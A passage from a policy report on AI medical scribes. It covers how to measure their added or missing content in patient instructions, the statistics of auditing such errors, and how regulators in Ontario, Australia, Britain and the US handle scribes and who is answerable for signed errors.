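Those edits may be correct, but a model trained on them could learn to fabricate. In a test with partly synthetic hospital summaries, Jeong and colleagues found that training on the raw edits made models add more unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported edits first largely avoided this and kept much of the benefit. A buyer whose vendor trains its model on clinicians' edits should ask whether the vendor filters them this way.

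Even careful editing doesn't necessarily improve a document. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviews patients and drafts a note and a message for a doctor to approve. The doctors edited often, and in 40% of cases they believed they had a clinically significant reason to. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after the edits.

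The size of an edit doesn't show how important it is. Changing "You will have an X-ray" to "You may have an X-ray" replaces one word, or about 0.4% of a 240-word page, while deleting a friendly opening paragraph could easily remove 10%.

Edits can still point to possible errors. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them, which suggests the drafts tended to sound too sure. But Guo and colleagues, who also studied edits, had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. An auditor needs the transcript to tell whether a doctor who added "may" was restoring what they said in the visit or had second thoughts.

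### Denominators and sample size

A clinic can report the same errors as a share of items, documents or visits, and the results will look very different. In the two mock consultations, 7 of the 20 items of advice (35%) had no support in the visit, and both documents (100%) contained at least one unsupported item.

If errors occur independently, the two rates are related by a simple formula:

share of documents with an error = 1 − (1 − share of items with an error)^(items per document)

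Suppose 1.5% of items are unsupported, close to the share of note sentences in which Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations. In a document with 12 items, the chance that all 12 are sound is 0.985 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 83%. About 17% of documents would therefore contain at least one unsupported item. The table shows how quickly the figure rises with longer documents:

| Items that are unsupported | 6 items per document | 12 items | 24 items |
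|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |

Errors tend to cluster, because a poor recording or a confusing visit can cause several at once. The audit by Fox and colleagues found about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If these had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 37% of notes, but they affected only 31%. The formula is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the share of affected documents.

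Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. If reviewers check 300 documents and find no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of documents checked. In a health system with 100,000 visits a year, a 1% rate would mean faulty documents for 1,000 visits. If the reviewers notice only half of the faulty documents, the limit doubles to about 2%.

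Small samples also give imprecise error rates when they do contain errors. Fox and colleagues found a rate of 27.8% in the 115 notes they reviewed again, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. They point out that an audit of this size shows a product's rough error rate but can't distinguish two products whose rates are ten percentage points apart. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 35% would require around 330 drafts from each product. It would take more if many of the drafts came from the same few clinicians, since one person's visits tend to produce similar errors.

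Checking by hand is slow. The nurse practitioners who checked edited hospital summaries for Jeong and colleagues spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgments, or 18 minutes each. Patient instructions are shorter, but at that pace 300 of them would take 90 hours. Software can do the first search much more cheaply. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls for all 565 notes, less than a dollar each. A clinic with limited staff could use models to flag possible errors, then have clinicians check those and read a smaller random sample in full to find what the models missed.

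### Deleted recordings

An audit requires a record of what people said. Harvey and colleagues report that Hawaii Pacific Health's vendor deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days. The Permanente Medical Group, a large Californian practice, introduced a scribe in October 2023 that does not keep audio, according to an abstract reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025). Included Health does not keep its visit transcripts.

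Recordings of medical visits are among the most sensitive things a clinic can hold, and deleting them protects patients' privacy. But if the instructions recommend ice and the recording is gone, an auditor can't check whether the doctor recommended it. The clinician's signed note is a weak substitute because it may contain the same error or include advice the clinician added later.

If recordings are kept for only 30 days, a clinic that samples once a quarter can audit only the last third of the visits. Sampling a few visits each week solves this if the reviewers finish in time or the clinic has permission to keep the sampled recordings longer. The clinic should also save the unedited drafts, which some systems may overwrite when the clinician starts typing. Neither measure helps a patient who questions a visit outside the sample.

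Software that checks the drafts may send whole transcripts to outside companies, so the clinic needs agreements with those companies first. Removing identifying details helps, but Fox and colleagues advise replacing names consistently in the transcript and the draft instead of blanking them out. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the scribe invented a name.

A clinic that can't keep recordings can play mock consultations to its scribe, as Fox and colleagues did. These contain no patient data, and the clinic can repeat the test whenever the product changes. It should record the date of each test, because none of the three vendors in their audit provided a version number. But actors in a quiet room are easier to transcribe than real patients, so the results may be better than in everyday use.

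### Audits of patient instructions

No published audit appears to have counted unsupported items and omissions in patient instructions drafted from visit transcripts. Each of the closest studies lacks a necessary part of such an audit.

Major and colleagues had the right documents for counting errors, 1,007 of the scribe's patient summaries that no clinician had edited, but they measured only how easy the summaries were to read. The study of kidney clinics in San Francisco did not count errors either.

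*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) includes a guide for labelling errors in patient summaries drafted from written records of hospital stays. Reviewers mark statements that the record doesn't support or that contradict it, along with wrong medical facts. But the guide explicitly allows general medical advice of the kind that patient summaries often contain, so it would probably allow both the ice in the invented knee visit and the bland food in the gastroenteritis draft.

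*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that an LLM judge gave 103 summaries an average factual accuracy score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the errors were small inaccuracies or unsupported inferences. The researchers examined a set of low scores and found that the main cause was stylistic: the summaries didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. An average close to 1 can hide a dangerous error, since one wrong dose among 100 correct statements would still score 0.99.

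A clinic or vendor could fill this gap by adapting the instrument that Fox and colleagues released. They would need to shorten its list of facts to what a patient has to know at home, and replace the instruction to reject whatever is defensible with a paraphrase standard. They would also need to add a separate category for general advice, so that reviewers can count an unrequested line about ice even when they agree with it. They could start with the 57 visits in PriMock57, which are enough to test the method but too few for a reliable error rate.

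## What public audits have found and regulators require

Public bodies have not counted errors in patient instructions either. Their findings are about clinicians' notes and letters, and their rules mostly rely on a clinician to catch fabricated items before the patient acts on them.

### Ontario's approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the Canadian province approved 20 AI scribe vendors that healthcare providers can buy from. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and each returned the notes its software wrote. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which advised on the purchase, assessed the notes. They found at least one error in the notes from each of the 20 approved vendors.

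| What the evaluators found | Approved vendors, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information, including treatment steps nobody mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key details about mental health missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Such details missing in both tests | 6 |

The invented steps included a referral for therapy and an order for blood tests. In patient instructions, either could leave a patient waiting for an appointment that nobody had booked. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" and a mention of anxiety, although neither masses nor anxiety came up in the recordings.

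These are counts of vendors, so a product with one invented line counts the same as a product with ten. Two recordings also can't show how often such errors would happen in a clinic. The products may be less accurate than the results suggest, because vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have run each recording several times. Participants in a C.D. Howe Institute (2026) discussion noted that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and the software has probably changed since.

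Accuracy counted for little in the choice of vendors. It was worth 20 of 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points in total but had no minimum on any single criterion, so one that scored zero for accuracy could still pass easily. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 accuracy points.

The auditor recommended more weight for accuracy, security and bias controls, and a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the first recommendation, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together gave these subjects enough weight. It accepted the second, promising minimum scores to emphasise security and privacy, but did not mention accuracy. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), doctors who use scribes were more troubled by the agency's reliance on what vendors reported about their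 own products than by the invented content, which they argue was not the main finding.

According to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review them, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the software did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore such a confirmation step for future purchases. The step would record only that a doctor clicked a button, which a busy doctor could do without reviewing the notes carefully.

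### Errors that patients in England noticed

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, began its research after people told its local branches that AI scribes were putting errors in their records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which it published in July 2026, combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people sent in.

One patient wrote that they had received a summary with a wrong diagnosis. They worked in healthcare, so they recognised the mistake and reported it, but a patient without medical training might have believed it. The service eventually corrected the summary but called the error a typo. The patient described the experience as "very traumatising".

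More cases followed in August. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A patient who relied on that summary could run out of medicine without knowing to ask for more. A verbatim-only rule would not have prevented this omission, because it restricts only what a draft may add.

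The 44 stories can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people with a complaint are more likely to send one in. One person wrote in to say that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

Patients may also not know that an AI scribe was involved. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of one being used, though many of those visits presumably had no scribe. A patient who doesn't know about the software will report a strange line as the doctor's mistake, if they report it at all. If the clinic then records it as a typo, it has no record that the scribe made the error.

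### How much harm is on record

Most of the published evidence concerns harm that errors could cause. The Ontario audit warns that inaccurate notes could lead to inadequate or harmful treatment. A 2025 study of five scribe platforms, mentioned in The Hospitalist, found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm.

*Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of these users, 45 reported errors often or always, including 20 who described errors with significant to critical implications. The survey's abstract does not report whether any patient was harmed. 55% of the users rated the scribe's documents better than standard notes.

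The patient in Healthwatch England's account said the misdiagnosis caused distress. Neither that publication nor the Ontario audit reports a physical injury caused by an AI scribe's error.

This is weak evidence of safety, because such an injury would be hard to trace. If the man with gastroenteritis in the mock consultation had followed his draft instructions, avoided solid food for a week and become weak, he would probably have blamed the illness. Without a recording, nobody could show that his doctor never gave the advice. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's oversight agency, notes that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts. GAO also found few independent studies of accuracy. The agency states that the briefing is not an audit, so its warning that inaccuracies "may result in patient harm" describes a possible risk and does not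 document a case.

### Australia's line at what the clinician stated

If a hurried clinician signs those gastroenteritis instructions as GPT-4o wrote them, the patient will read two pieces of advice that his doctor never gave. The advice to avoid solid food is doubtful, but the advice to seek help for blood in his stool is useful.

Australia's rule comes closest to addressing this problem. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under its guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates conversations into written records, without adding clinical content or suggestions "not explicitly stated by the health professional". It may also summarise and draft letters without becoming a device. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments, tests or follow-up that the clinician did not identify is likely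 to be a device. If it is, the supplier must register it or qualify for an exemption.

The legal limit is therefore close to the paraphrase standard. Rewording is allowed, but clinical inference is risky for the vendor. Even a tool that suggests billing codes stays outside the device rules only if it works from terms people explicitly mentioned. A tool that follows the inference standard Augnito defends would be hard to keep outside those rules.

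The TGA has not ruled on the features in the next table, so the middle column is a reading of its guidance:

| Feature | Likely to be a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the doctor's advice in plain language | No | It communicates what the doctor said |
| Tells the clinician that the ibuprofen has no dose | Probably not | It checks for missing data without suggesting a value |
| Displays a standard leaflet on knee strains | No | It does not apply the information to one patient |
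| Picks advice from the leaflet to suit this patient | Yes | It turns reference information into a treatment suggestion |
| Proposes a warning sign the doctor forgot | Probably | It suggests follow-up that the doctor did not identify |

Under the last row, a prompt that reminds doctors about missing safety-netting may bring more regulation than software that produces a page with no warnings and doesn't flag the omission, even though the prompt could protect patients. The TGA exempts some software that only makes recommendations to a health professional and shows how it reached them, but the supplier must notify the regulator and still meet safety requirements.

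The status of the two invented lines is less clear. The TGA judges a product by its intended purpose, based on the supplier's claims, the design and how a reasonable person would use it. A disclaimer does not exempt a product whose features recommend treatment. But the guidance does not specify how often a scribe can add advice by accident before the additions count as part of its function. If the TGA decided that a product was an unregistered device, the supplier would have to remove the function, stop selling the product or seek approval. None of these steps would correct the page the patient already has. The rule also treats the doubtful food advice and the useful warning alike, because the doctor stated neither.

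RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes an earlier TGA review in which users reported that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified. In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, an official describes "scope creep" and a lack of monitoring, and suggests enforcement could follow within 12 months.

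### Britain's exemption for reviewed summaries

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), makes a similar distinction but is more explicit about accidents. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, says that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe or summarise a visit for a clinician to review. Drafting letters and discharge summaries for review is also outside the device rules. The maker must not intend the product to provide recommendations or other information beyond what people discussed in the visit.

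The guidance also covers software whose output includes hallucinated information. Unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", so the food advice alone would not make the scribe a device. The MHRA expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before relying on warnings. A well-tested rule against additions would be one way to do that. But the guidance explicitly leaves products that are not devices to others, so it is unclear what would happen if the maker of an exempt scribe did little about hallucinations.

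In every exempt example where the product produces a document, a clinician reviews it. One of the regulated examples is an agent that saves records without review and orders tests on its own. A product that sent patients instructions that no clinician had read would fall between these examples, and the guidance includes none like it. The hurried clinician did review the instructions, at least formally.

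The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls the decision a departure from earlier NHS guidance, which required suppliers to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, to join the NHS list of scribe suppliers. Eleven weeks before the change, the Ontario auditor had cited that requirement as an example of how to limit inaccuracies. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

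The old requirement to register these products as Class I devices may have offered less protection than its supporters suggest. Suppliers had to declare responsibility for their products, but no independent body had to test whether the products invented advice, because outside certification in Britain starts at Class IIa, one step above Class I.

### What NHS England expects of hospitals

Medical device rules don't cover simple scribes, so much of the oversight falls to the organisations that buy them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders also signed by the head of the MHRA, says that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving anything the software generates before relying on it for patient care. It says boards should make sure that staff know outputs may be inaccurate and how to report incidents,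 and that someone monitors the risks. The letter lists automation bias among the risks to consider.

It also says contracts should give hospitals the right to monitor and address performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. Such an update can change how often a scribe adds advice without visibly changing the product. Earlier NHS guidance, summarised in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and complete the documents required by DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing clinical risk when introducing health software. It also lists questions for suppliers about transcription and the documents drafted from it.

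The letter sets no maximum error rate or method for counting errors, and the field has no common audit standard. A hospital could comply by checking notes for wrong drug names without checking patient instructions. If it did audit the instructions, it might find the food advice and learn that its scribe tends to add such lines. Auditing is the only British arrangement likely to reveal the error after the clinician has signed.

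### The United States

US federal rules on this point are still unsettled. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency accepted comments until 19 October.

The FDA's discussion paper would rank a software function by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Informational text would rank lower than an automatic order, and a wrong dose would rank higher than a needless reminder to rest. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the paper does not specify which functions count as devices or how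 much testing each level of risk would require. The firm thinks formal policy could take months or years, so for now the paper would do nothing about either invented line.

A California law known as AB 3030 regulates AI-generated messages to patients rather than the software that produces them. Since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

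The law doesn't define how careful that review must be. If the hurried clinician skimmed the gastroenteritis instructions, the clinic would probably treat them as exempt, and the patient would receive the food advice with no notice and no prompt to call with questions. If nobody had read the draft, the clinic would have to include the notice, so he would know that AI wrote the instructions but not which lines his doctor never said. A clinic can also choose to include the notice on reviewed instructions.

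### Who answers for a signed line

The clinician is the first person answerable for the food advice. The TGA makes health professionals responsible for verifying what goes into a patient's record, and NHS England places a similar duty on users. Patients seem to want this check too. In Healthwatch England's poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

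Relying on clinician review is a weakness because clinicians miss many errors, as the simulations of portal replies showed. None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires a check that the review happened. Healthwatch England has asked regulators for consistent guidance on how staff should check summaries and where patients can report problems.

The clinic or hospital is responsible for how it uses the software. If it gives clinicians 30 seconds per draft, or turns on automatic sending, it makes missed errors more likely. The vendor wrote the prompt and chose the model, but where its product is not a medical device, its obligations depend heavily on the contract. No court appears to have decided how to divide blame among the clinician, the clinic and the vendor. It is also uncertain whether a quick signature would count as a review, and whether a vendor that knew its scribe often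 added advice could still call the additions unintended.

The Ontario auditor recommends live demonstrations and minimum scores. A buyer could apply both to patient instructions before purchase by playing its own mock visits to each product and rejecting any whose instructions include a made-up dose or omit an urgent warning. The contract can let the buyer repeat the test after every model update and require the vendor to report known patterns of added advice. It should also specify who will contact patients when an audit finds an error in instructions they have already taken home.
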